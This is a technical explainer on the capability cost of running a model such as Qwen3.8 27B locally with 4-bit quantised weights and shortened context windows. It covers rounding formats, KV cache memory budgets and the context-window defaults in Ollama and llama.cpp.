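# Running large language models with 4-bit weights and short context windows: what it costs in capability and how to measure it

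## What is cut when a model runs on a personal machine

Qwen3.8 27B is a large language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers that training produced, about 27 billion of them, and they make up nearly all of the model. At full precision, which for this and most other models is a 16-bit number format called BF16, they take up 55 GB. A good consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, has 24 GB of memory.

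People who run a large language model at home cut it down, usually in two ways. They store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantisation. They also shorten the context window, so the model can take in less text at a time than its developer designed it for. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) lists one widely used 4-bit file of that model, of a type called Q4_K_M, at 17 GB. On a 24 GB card, that leaves room for about 64,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, designed it for 262,144 tokens.

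A 24 GB graphics card is already a generous assumption. In Valve's November 2026 survey of computers used with its Steam games store, only 2.32% had one, while 35.01% had 8 GB cards, 20.81% had 12 GB and 17.07% had 16 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. People who run language models probably own better hardware than the average player, but most of those who might try the model on a computer they already have still cannot fit even the 17 GB file on its graphics card.

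### What has to fit in memory

A weight is a number that a model multiplies an input by. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give 1.0. Where two such connections end at the same point, the computer adds the two products. A language model arranges these sums in layers, 64 of them in Qwen3.8 27B, and the results of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training fixes the weights, so they take up the same space whether the user types a one-line question or a whole novel.

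Qwen3.8 27B processes text as tokens from a vocabulary of about 248,000. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. An answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes through the weights.

The bit width is the number of bits used to store each weight. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and 4 bits only 16, so quantisation rounds each weight to a much coarser scale. Files described as 4-bit often average closer to 5 bits per weight because some parts of the model are kept at higher precision. The original weights cannot be recovered from the smaller file.

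The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can hold at once. Docker's *Configuration options*, part of the manual for a program that runs models, defines it as covering both the input and the generated output, so a long document leaves less room for the answer. Many models now produce reasoning text before they answer, and this text also counts toward the limit.

The context window also takes up memory, in the form of the KV cache. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. Recomputing them for the whole text at each step would be too slow, so the program stores them. The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the cache grows with every token. For Qwen3.8 27B, Migdał puts the cache at about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens, or some 18 GB at the full window, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up. A 24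 GB card cannot hold both, so an owner who has already quantised the weights shortens the window as well.

Both the weights and the cache need to sit in fast memory, because the processor has to read nearly all of the weights and much of the cache again for each new token. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB a second from its own memory. Ordinary dual-channel DDR4-3600 desktop memory provides about 58 GB a second, enough to read a 17 GB file three or four times a second at best. A Hugging Face user with a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti and 128 GB of ordinary memory asked how to run a model well for a coding tool that needed about 50,000 tokens of context. The reply was that keeping part of the model in ordinary memory would give fewer than 6 tokens a second.

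In Migdał's runs on hard science questions, the model at its default setting got its best scores with around 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question. At 6 tokens a second, each answer would take more than twenty minutes.

Apple's recent computers are a middle case because their main processor and graphics processor share one pool of fairly fast memory. In felineflock's August 2026 Hacker News thread, *Why your local LLM feels dumber than it is*, the owner of an Apple machine with 48 GB of memory reported about 13 tokens a second from this model.

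### Who runs models locally, and why

Running a model locally means running it on a machine the user controls, without an outside company's service. The usual tools are llama.cpp, an open-source program that many of the others build on, and easier-to-use ones such as Ollama and LM Studio. The machine is often a laptop or gaming desktop, but it can also be an institution's server. *MITRA* (2026), an assistant built by physicists to search a research collaboration's internal documents, runs a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-weight model on the collaboration's own 15 GB graphics cards.

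The broadest data on what people run comes from machines that their owners left open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan that found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. The Q4_K_M file type was on 48% of them. Of all the formats found, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. These figures are only a rough guide to home use, because about a third of the machines were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and people who leave a server open are not typical. But Q4_K_M also ranked first on home and telecom networks.

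*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines why people run open models themselves. It analyses a sample of discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who do this, drawn from more than 50,000 posts between March 2023 and January 2025. Control mattered a great deal to these users. One had their workflows broken when a hosted service changed without notice, which doesn't happen with a model file stored on one's own disk. The wish for independence also included being able to use a model without an internet connection. Others cared about privacy. One member used language models in therapy work and could not send anything to an outside company because they had to protect patients.

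*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) used open-weight models on local machines to write scripts that prepare data from long-running population studies. The paper points out that this approach sends no sensitive data to an external service and has no charge per query.

But privacy depends on more than where the model runs. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traced prompts through the consumer software that serves local models and found that its components copy, keep and expose prompt data independently of one another. The 175,108 open machines are a cruder example of the same problem.

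Whether running a model locally saves money depends on the workload. One forum member in Lee and colleagues' sample calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to recover its price in savings on OpenAI's models. Members also recognised that hosted services remain cheaper for very long contexts. Once the hardware is in place, local use reliably keeps the cost of each additional experiment low.

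Where a model runs does not affect the quality of its answers. The same 4-bit file with the same settings should do equally well on a personal machine or on a rented graphics card in a data centre, so tests can run on rented hardware. Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented cards rather than tie up a laptop for a long series of benchmarks. But the cuts the owner made to fit the model on the machine can change the quality.

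### What people mean by "the local model is worse"

Lee and colleagues noticed that forum members often shared 4-bit and 8-bit model files without any standard test of their quality, so users were unsure how the copies compared with the originals. They therefore judge by impression, and use "the local model is worse" to mean at least three separate things.

One loss comes from rounding the weights to 4 bits, which slightly disturbs every calculation in the model, whatever the prompt. Running the 4-bit and BF16 files of the same model on the same questions, with the same context window, isolates this loss. A file with more bits per weight would reduce it.

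A short context window does not change a model's weights, but it limits how much text the model can read and produce. If the program drops the beginning of a document to fit the window, the model cannot use that part, and if the window fills up during an answer, the model cannot finish it. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* reports that glm-ocr, a model that reads text from images, returned nothing under Ollama's default window of 4,096 tokens, a failure that could easily have been mistaken for a fault in the model.

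Many people still get a short context window by default. *Context length*, a page of Ollama's documentation, gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 GB of graphics memory and recommends at least 64,000 for coding tools and web search. Someone who installs Ollama on a 16 GB card and keeps the default has a sixteenth of the recommended minimum. Qwen3.8 27B produces about 8,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard question, which would not fit in that window even without the answer.

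There is also a gap in capability between a 27-billion-weight model and the much larger frontier models, the strongest of their day, which users can normally reach only through their developers' services. This gap would remain even if the smaller model ran on a computer with unlimited memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, Qwen lists 30.8 for Qwen3.8 27B and 40.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The gap varies a lot with the task, and Qwen3.8 27B is ahead on some coding tests in the same table. Where the gap exists, closing it takes a better model, not more bits per weight or a longer context window.

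Everyday complaints tend to mix up these causes. A commenter in felineflock's thread was delighted with Qwen3.8 27B on an Apple laptop, but found it slow and unreliable beyond about 80,000 tokens, and in need of more supervision than Claude. If the copy was quantised, the rounding may do more damage on long inputs. The laptop may have been running short of memory, or a 27-billion-weight model may handle long tasks less well than Claude at any precision. The commenter could not tell which, because the comparison changed the model, the hardware and possibly the precision at once.

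Some disappointing results have nothing to do with 4-bit weights or short context. Another commenter in the thread blamed the chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. If the downloaded file lacks the right template, the program may silently substitute a generic one, and the model still writes fluently but less well. The same commenter suspected that many people use their program's default sampling settings, which control how it picks each token, and then compare the results with benchmark scores obtained with the recommended settings. A tester who overlooks these problems will wrongly attribute their effects to the 4-bit weights.

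The weights and the context window also compete for the same memory. With Qwen3.8 27B, each gigabyte saved on weights makes room for about 14,000 more tokens of context, so a smaller, less precise file can be better for a long coding session but worse for short questions. Choosing between them requires knowing how much capability each cut loses, and opinions differ on the loss from compressing the weights. One view, roughly how Rose introduces the technique, is that 4-bit storage gives up only a little accuracy to fit a capable model on a laptop. The other, which Migdał found in many Reddit threads, is that quantised copies, even 8-bit ones, are markedly worse than the model the developer advertised.

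## How weights are stored in 4 bits

The loss from 4-bit weights depends on the rounding method. Many methods are in use, but most share the same core. Each layer of a model has several large tables of weights, called tensors. A quantising program splits each tensor into short runs of neighbouring weights, called blocks or groups. It stores a 4-bit code for each weight, which picks one of 16 levels, and a scale for each block, which is a fairly precise number that sets the spacing between those levels. The software running the model then multiplies each code by its block's scale to get a number close to the original weight.

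### One block worked by hand

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compared 13 of llama.cpp's file types on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and set out the rounding they share. For a block with a scale and nothing else, it comes down to two steps:

q = clip(round(w / s), −8, 7)

ŵ = s × q

Here w is the original weight, s the scale, q the code and ŵ the weight the model uses. Clipping replaces any code outside the range with the nearest code inside it.

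Weights are stored in blocks, usually of 32, but this example uses eight: 0.80, −0.10, 0.33, 0.07, 0.52, 0.24, 0.61 and 0.16. Each weight becomes an integer code from −8 to 7, and the weight furthest from zero, 0.80, sets the scale. Early versions of llama.cpp never used −8. A 2023 code change, *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization*, let the scale be negative so that the weight furthest from zero maps to −8. The scale here is therefore 0.80 / −8 = −0.10. Dividing 0.33 by the scale gives −3.3, which rounds to −3, so the model uses −3 × −0.10 = 0.30 instead of 0.33.

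The other common version adds an offset m, the value of the lowest level:

q = clip(round((w − m) / s), 0, 15)

ŵ = m + s × q

The lowest weight in the block is −0.10, so m = −0.10. The 15 steps between the 16 levels now span only −0.10 to 0.80, so the scale is 0.90 / 15 = 0.06.

| Original weight | Code, scale only | Weight used | Code, with offset | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −8 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 |
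| −0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.33 | −3 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.32 |
| 0.07 | −1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 0.52 | −5 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.24 | −2 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.26 |
| 0.61 | −6 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.62 |
| 0.16 | −2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.14 |

The offset reduces the largest error from 0.04 to 0.02. Nearly all the weights in this block are positive, so without an offset the codes from 2 to 7 represent values between −0.20 and −0.70, where the block has no weights. The offset lets those codes represent values in the range the weights occupy. It would help much less in a block whose weights are spread evenly around zero, and it requires storing one more number per block.

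### Why a bit matters and why blocks are small

Rounding a weight to the nearest level changes it by at most half a step in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, the variance (the average squared error) is Δ²/12, where Δ is the step size. A b-bit format has 2^b levels separated by 2^b − 1 steps, so if the weights range from −a to a, Δ = 2a / (2^b − 1).

Five bits give 31 steps and 4 bits give 15, so dropping from 5 to 4 bits makes each step about 2.07 times as wide and multiplies the error variance by 4.3. Dropping from 4 to 3 bits leaves 7 steps and multiplies the variance by 4.6. For the worked block, the formula predicts a variance of 0.00083 with a step of 0.10 and 0.00030 with a step of 0.06. The errors in the table give lower values, 0.00069 and 0.00019, mainly because two of the eight weights fall exactly on a level. Kurt warns that the rule is approximate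 and breaks down where the program clips weights or where a few weights are extreme. Some errors also do more harm than others, and four times the variance doesn't necessarily produce four times as many wrong answers.

Small blocks limit how many weights an extreme weight can affect. Suppose the 0.61 in the example had been 2.40. Without an offset, the scale would have to be −0.30. The weights 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33 would then all become 0.30, and 0.07 would become zero. The step between values would triple, multiplying the error variance of the other weights by nine. One such weight reduces the precision of 31 others in a block of 32 and 127 others in a group of 128. With a single scale for a whole tensor, it could affect millions.

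Smaller blocks use more space for scales. A 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight in a block of 128 weights, 0.5 bits in a block of 32 and 1 bit in a block of 16.

### llama.cpp's formats, and counting the bits

Q4_0, the simplest of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats, stores weights in blocks of 32 with one 16-bit scale per block. Each block takes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 adds a 16-bit offset to each block, bringing the total to 5 bits per weight.

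The newer K-formats make room for an offset by quantising the scales too. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, a copy of the original description on scuttle.klotz.me, gives the layout of the 4-bit version, Q4_K. Each super-block holds 256 weights in eight blocks of 32. Each block has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit offset, and two more precise numbers shared by the whole super-block convert these back to real values. In C-Kernel-Engine, a project that implements the format, the two shared numbers take 4 bytes, the 6-bit scales and offsets take 12, and the codes take 128. The total is 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.

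The developer ikawrakow, who maintains a variant of llama.cpp, built another format that uses exactly 4.5 bits per weight, with blocks of 16 weights, unevenly spaced levels and no separate offset. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better) by 1.77% over the 16-bit model, compared with 2.9% for the K-format file Q4_K_S.

The tensors kept at higher precision bring whole files above 4.5 bits per weight, and the letters at the end of Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M, for small and medium, refer to different recipes for choosing them. The real figure is easy to work out by dividing the size of the quantised file by the size of the 16-bit file and multiplying by 16. Kurt's Q4_K_M file was 69.41% smaller than the original, so it took up 30.59% of the space, and 0.3059 × 16 is 4.89 bits. The same sum for his other files gives these figures:

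| File type | Reduction from 16-bit | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 71.03% | 4.64 |
| Q4_K_S | 70.83% | 4.67 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.41% | 4.89 |
| Q4_1 | 68.11% | 5.10 |
| Q5_K_M | 64.35% | 5.70 |
| Q8_0 | 46.87% | 8.50 |

The manual page for *quantize*, the llama.cpp program that makes these files, lists 4.8944 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 4.6672 for Q4_K_S on the base version of the model, which agrees with the estimates from file sizes. Kurt's text puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits, but that is the figure for a single Q4_K block and doesn't match his own file sizes. Using the ratio of file sizes also avoids the common mistake of confusing GiB with GB. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, so 4.58 GiB and 4.9 GB are the same file size.

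These fractions of a bit matter on a machine with little memory. If the size ratio between Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M in the table also held for Qwen3.8 27B, its Q4_K_S file would be about 0.8 GB smaller than the 17 GB Q4_K_M file, leaving room for roughly 11,000 more tokens of context.

### Spending the precision where it counts

Plain rounding treats all errors alike, but the effect of an error in a weight depends on the activation, the number the weight multiplies. An error of 0.04 shifts the result by 0.004 if the activation is 0.1 and by 0.4 if it is 10. Activations depend on the text, so finding out which are usually large requires running sample text, called calibration data, through the original model.

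AWQ reduces the rounding error on weights that are multiplied by large activations. Before rounding, it scales those weights up and divides the matching activations by the same factor, so the product stays the same. In the worked block, where the step is 0.10, plain rounding turns the weight 0.24 into 0.20. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.48, it rounds to 0.50, and halving the activation makes the effective weight 0.25. The error is then 0.01 instead of 0.04. This works as long as the doubled weight doesn't become the largest in its block, because that would widen the step for all the others. AWQ's scaling can also be applied before writing a model to one of llama.cpp's file types, as Qwen's documentation shows.

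GPTQ rounds a weight tensor one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the rounding error. If the weights 0.33 and 0.24 always receive the same activation, only their sum, 0.57, matters. Rounding each to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to 0.50. GPTQ would round 0.33 to 0.30, add the missing 0.03 to the next weight, and round the resulting 0.27 to 0.30, for a sum of 0.60. The second weight ends up further from its original value, but the output is closer to the original. Real activations are only partly correlated, so GPTQ uses calibration data to estimate how much of each error to pass on.

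llama.cpp's own tool for this is the importance matrix. It runs calibration text through the model and adds up the squares of every activation, and llama.cpp calls these sums the importance scores. The reason for squaring is in IslamBouli and Jin (2026), in *AAAC*: the squared error that a column of weights adds to the output is proportional to its average squared activation times its squared rounding error. A quantiser can therefore choose each block's scale to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, and accept larger errors in weights that rarely matter.

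The calibration text should resemble the text the model will see, as the *llama.cpp* page of Qwen's documentation recommends. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, describes calibrating on long chats and tool calls in *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026), while most other files rely on short, Wikipedia-like passages. The choice of calibration text affects both the model and the measurements of drift. The name Q4_K_M does not show which text the maker used, or whether the maker used any.

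Another way to reduce error is to move the levels. IslamBouli and Jin describe any 4-bit format as a table of up to 16 levels, which are multiplied by the block's scale. In the integer formats the levels are evenly spaced. In NF4, best known from the BitsAndBytes software library, they follow a bell curve because most weights lie close to zero. If the table runs from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart next to zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. IslamBouli and Jin also learn two tables for each layer from calibration data, so that each small group of weights can use whichever fits it better.

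These methods recover only part of the loss. For Llama 3.1 8B in groups of 128, IslamBouli and Jin measured a perplexity of 6.24 at 16 bits, 6.82 after plain 4-bit rounding, 6.65 with AWQ and 6.56 with their own method. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, includes a similar test on the same model and text, with the same 6.24 at 16 bits, but 6.96 after plain rounding and 6.92 with GPTQ. GPTQ's gain of 0.04 was less than a third of the 0.14 difference between the two implementations of plain rounding, which used the same group size.

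### Different bit widths in one file

A 4-bit file can store some tensors with a different number of bits. In 2023 llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* changed Q4_K_S to use 6 bits for two tensors in each of the first two layers. On Llama 2 the file grew from 3.563 to 3.592 GB, less than 1%, and perplexity fell from 6.0041 to 5.9138. The gains on Llama 1 were much smaller. The quantising program now lets the user choose a format for each tensor or turn off the mixing.

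Unsloth tested 121 configurations of Qwen3.5 35B to find the best mix of bit widths, varying one kind of tensor at a time. For each, it measured KL divergence, which is how far the quantised model's next-token probabilities are from the original's (zero means identical). The most sensitive tensor was ssm_out, the output of a kind of layer that carries a running state forward through the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. Cutting it to 2 bits raised the divergence a lot and saved hardly any space, because the tensor is small. An importance matrix greatly reduced the damage, but there was still reason not to cut this tensor. The attention tensors, which the model uses to look back at earlier tokens, were also sensitive.

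The feed-forward tensors tolerated much more quantization and hold most of the weights, so they were the best place to save space in this model. The ffn_up and ffn_gate tensors were generally fine at 3 bits, and ffn_down was slightly more sensitive. Unsloth ties the finding on attention to hybrid models, which combine both kinds of layer, and it may not carry over to a model built entirely on attention.

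### Floating-point formats with 4 bits

The levels in MXFP4 and NVFP4 are floating-point numbers with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. These bits allow the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus, as listed in the code of qwantize, a software library for such formats. Zero appears twice, so there are only 15 distinct levels. They are closer together near zero than at the ends, much as in NF4.

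MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so it uses 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two, according to AMD. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses 4.5 bits per weight because it stores an 8-bit scale for each group of 16. Red Hat says it also has a single, more precise scale for the whole tensor.

The worked block shows how restricting the scale to a power of two adds error. Its largest weight, 0.80, would land on the top level of 6 with a scale of 0.133, but the nearest scales in MXFP4 are 0.125 and 0.25. With 0.125, the weight 0.80 becomes 0.75, and 0.61 becomes 0.50 because there is no level between 4 and 6. NVFP4 can use a scale closer to 0.133, which keeps 0.80 nearly intact, but the same gap would still round 0.61 down to about 0.53.

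NVFP4 and MXFP4 exist because some hardware, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly, whereas K-format weights have to be converted back to higher precision first. Quality results are better for NVFP4 than for MXFP4. Red Hat's NVFP4 models with 70 billion weights or more kept about 99% of their accuracy, and smaller ones kept somewhat less. Unsloth found MXFP4 much worse than Q4_K on many tensors and dropped it from its mixed files. On Qwen3.5 35B, an MXFP4 file of 18.17 GB had a mean KL divergence of 0.0272, against 0.0192 for a Q4_K_M file of 18.49 GB.

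A rounding method that helps one format can hurt another. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 7.21 to 7.71. QuaRot, which mixes the columns of a tensor to spread out extreme values and works well with integer formats, raised it to 8.45. They think this is probably because small blocks already handle extreme values locally, and the mixing destroys the local pattern that the block scales depend on.

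### Training with the rounding built in

The methods described so far start from a finished model, while quantisation-aware training includes the rounding in training. At each step, the model computes its answers with rounded weights, and training then adjusts a full-precision copy of those weights. Over many steps, this produces weights that still work once rounded. Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, consider this too expensive for models with billions of weights if they have to be retrained from scratch. People who make 4-bit copies for home use can seldom afford it. A developer that is training the model anyway is in a better position to use this method.

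Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for example, was officially released in 4-bit integers. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a converted copy built to match that release. The copy stores most of the model in a modified Q4_0 that approximates the format used in training, and the rest in 8 bits, for an average of 4.549 bits per weight. At 544 GiB, it is far too large for any home computer. When testing such a model, the reference is the developer's own 4-bit file. Converting that file to a different 4-bit format rounds the weights a second time, to levels the model was not trained for. llama.cpp's manual warns that requantising weights in this way can severely reduce quality.

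### What a test of a 4-bit file covers

Files with the same label can differ, even for the same model. Unsloth's benchmarks of Qwen3.5 35B include three Q4_K_M files by different makers. Unsloth's own file was 18.49 GB and had a mean KL divergence from the original model of 0.0192. Bartowski's was 19.77 GB with a divergence of 0.0182, and AesSedai's was 20.62 GB with a divergence of 0.0096. AesSedai's file was also closer to the original than bartowski's Q5_K_M, which had a divergence of 0.0106 and was 2.5 GB larger. Different calibration text may explain some of the variation in divergence, but not the variation in size.

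Results vary more across methods. Afrin and colleagues applied six 4-bit methods to two coding models with 7 billion weights each. AQLM, which represents groups of weights as combinations of entries from learned tables, matched or beat full precision. QuIP#, which mixes the columns before rounding as QuaRot does, fell furthest below full precision.

"4-bit" therefore refers to a family of formats, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the others. A good score for an NVFP4 model on a data-centre card is weak evidence that a Q4_K_M file will do well on a laptop, and one poor early upload is weak evidence against 4-bit weights in general. Testers should keep the exact file and record who made it, how many bits per weight it actually uses and, if the maker gives it, the calibration text. Without those details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a better-made file of the same name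 has since replaced it.

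## What a shorter context window saves and what it prevents

A shorter context window saves memory by limiting the KV cache, and how much it saves depends on the model's design. In each layer that looks back at earlier tokens, the model stores a key and a value for every token. It divides both among several heads, which are parts of the layer that look back independently of one another. Each token therefore takes up this much memory:

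bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

A tutorial on DEV Community, a site for programmers, calculates the size of the key-value cache for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. The head size is how many numbers a head stores for each key or value. At 16 bits, each number takes 2 bytes, so the cache needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, where the first 2 covers the key and the value. A window of 32,768 tokens takes 4 GiB, almost as much as the model's 4.58 GiB Q4_K_M file. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 16 GiB, three and a half times as much as the weights. llama.cpp sets aside the cache for the whole window when it loads the model, so a large window uses that memory even if the conversation stays short.

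The formula applies only to layers that keep a key and a value for every token. Qwen3.6 27B, an earlier model of the same size as Qwen3.8 27B, has 64 layers, but only one in four is an ordinary attention layer, according to Qwen's description in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B*. The other 48 keep a running state whose size does not grow with the text. With 4 key-value heads of size 256, the 16 attention layers need 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, or 2.15 GB for 32,768 tokens. That is close to the 2.3 GB that Migdał gives for Qwen3.8 27B. Counting all 64 layers would give 8.6 GB and lead to the wrong conclusion that a 24 GB card cannot hold the 4-bit file with even 32k tokens of context.

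The 27-billion-weight model therefore needs about half as much cache per token as the 8-billion-weight one. Rules of thumb based on model size don't account for this. Docker estimates 100 to 500 MB per 1,000 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B is within that range at 131 MB, but Qwen3.8 27B needs about 70 MB.

### Dividing up a 24 GB card

The Q4_K_M weights of Qwen3.8 27B take 17 GB of a 24 GB card, which nominally leaves 7 GB. Context takes 2.3 GB per 32k tokens, so about 96k tokens would nearly fill that space. But the program also needs working memory, image input needs another file, and the display often runs off the same card. The 64k tokens that Migdał allows bring the total to 21.6 GB, which leaves some room for these. His own coding benchmark reserved 98k tokens, which brings the total to about 24 GB, the limit of such a card.

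The table gives the total memory for weights and cache, in GB, for several ways of dividing it between the two. The rows with a compressed cache assume that storing it in 8 bits halves its size and storing it in 4 bits quarters it.

| Weights and cache | 32k tokens | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, Q4_K_M, 16-bit cache | 19.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Q4_K_M, 8-bit cache | 18.2 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
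| Qwen3.8 27B, Q4_K_M, 4-bit cache | 17.6 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 2-bit file, 16-bit cache | 13.0 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Q4_K_M, 16-bit cache | 9.2 | 13.5 | 22.1 | beyond its window |

Using fewer bits for the weights frees the most memory in a single step. The 2-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B is 10.7 GB, and the 6.3 GB it saves would hold about 90,000 more tokens. In Migdał's tests, though, it was at 2 bits that the model began to do noticeably worse at coding.

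A smaller model saves less memory than its size suggests if its cache takes up more memory. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a third as many weights as Qwen3.8 27B, but with 128k tokens of context it needs 22.1 GB, compared with 26.2 GB for Qwen3.8 27B.

Compressing the cache leaves room for a longer context. The same 21.6 GB holds 64k tokens with a 16-bit cache, 128k with an 8-bit one and the full 256k with a 4-bit one. Ollama's *FAQ* describes the loss from 8 bits as very small and usually unnoticeable. It describes the loss from 4 bits as small to medium and possibly more noticeable in longer contexts, which are the reason for compressing the cache. Ollama also expects more loss in models where many query heads share each key-value head. Qwen3.6 27B may be one of these, since it has 24 query heads for 4 key-value heads. These are rules of thumb, given without test scores. Anyone who tests a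 4-bit file should also note the precision of the cache, which Migdał kept at 16 bits throughout.

The remaining choice is to put part of the model in ordinary memory, which is slow. Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), a hobbyist's test of local coding models, includes a 17 GB model file run on a 16 GB card. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and with part of the model in ordinary memory, it produced no useful code within the 300-second limit.

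Spilling works better for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. llama.cpp can leave the expert weights in ordinary memory and keep the rest on the card. Qwen4 35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time. It also stores part of what it learned in a lookup table that the program can read from a solid-state drive. Even with the table on the drive, Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists 4-bit files of 20.5 to 24.7 GB, so a 24 GB card has less room for context with this model than with Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen designed it for a window of 1,048,576 tokens.

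### The window people get without choosing one

Ollama's default context window is about 4,000 tokens on small cards, 32k on machines with 24 to 48 GiB of graphics memory, and 256k on machines with more. Ollama recommends 64,000 tokens for coding tools and web search, which only the top group gets by default. A 24 GB card starts with half the recommended amount, even though it has room for all of it with the Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.8 27B.

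Ollama's documentation still listed these three levels at the end of May 2026, but the *FAQ* gives a default of 4,096 tokens for every machine. In late 2024 the default was 2,048, a figure Los Techies still repeated in June 2026. The surest check is the command `ollama ps`, which lists the window of each loaded model and how much of the model is on the graphics card.

llama.cpp starts from the window recorded in the model file, which would be 262,144 tokens for Qwen3.8 27B. According to Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for llama.cpp's server program, it then adjusts any settings the user has left open until the model fits in memory, and it may shrink the window to as little as 4,096 tokens. The same command can therefore produce different windows on two machines. Docker's program for running models uses 4,096 tokens if it runs llama.cpp underneath and the model's maximum if it runs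 vLLM.

Hosted copies of the same model usually come with the full window. UCSB's *Context Windows*, a help page for the university's AI service, lists Qwen3.8 27B with 256k tokens. A student who tries the model there and then installs it through Ollama on a 16 GB card gets a 4k window, a sixty-fourth of that size, unless they change the setting.

Ollama multiplies the size of the cache by the number of requests it handles in parallel, so a tester who runs four benchmark questions at once to save time needs memory for four context windows.

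### What happens when the window fills

llama.cpp's server refuses a prompt that is too long. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a small model to build a web server step by step and keeps the earlier messages in the conversation. The conversation soon runs into an error, which Docker (2026) shows as code 400 with a message that the request of 8,860 tokens exceeds the available context size. This is inconvenient, but at least the user knows what went wrong.

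If the prompt fits in the context window but the full answer does not, the model stops generating when the window is full. llama.cpp has an option called context shift that discards old tokens so the model can continue, but it is off by default. Many programs that run models give a cut-off answer the finish reason "length". A benchmark script that ignores the finish reason will score the unfinished answer as wrong and attribute the failure to the model.

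Ollama discards the oldest messages without giving an error when a conversation exceeds the context window. *Details matter with open source models* (2024), a post from the coding tool Aider, measured the effect on Aider's code editing test. The 16-bit version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B completed 71.4% of the problems with a window of at least 8k tokens, but 51.9% with Ollama's default at the time, 2k. The share of answers in the right format fell from 90.2% to 46.2%. A 2-bit version of the same model with an adequate window scored 61.7%, so the short window lowered the score about twice as much as cutting the weights to 2 bits. Each figure comes from one run, but these differences are much larger than the 1 or 2 points by which Aider expects scores to vary between runs.

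When a conversation outgrows a short context window, the oldest messages are lost. These often set out the task, so the model looks weak to the user. Los Techies describes coding sessions in which, around the third turn, the model begins to loop, contradict itself or delete code it has just written. Setting a window of 32k or 64k tokens fixed several of these failures.

LM Studio's developer page *get context length* warns that a model will behave erratically past its context limit and shows how to check in advance whether a conversation fits. LocalAI, another program for running models, can replace old messages with a summary. LocalAI's *Context compression* says this feature is off by default. Its example settings start compression when a request fills 75% of the window, keep the newest 8,000 tokens unchanged and limit the summary to 2,048 tokens.

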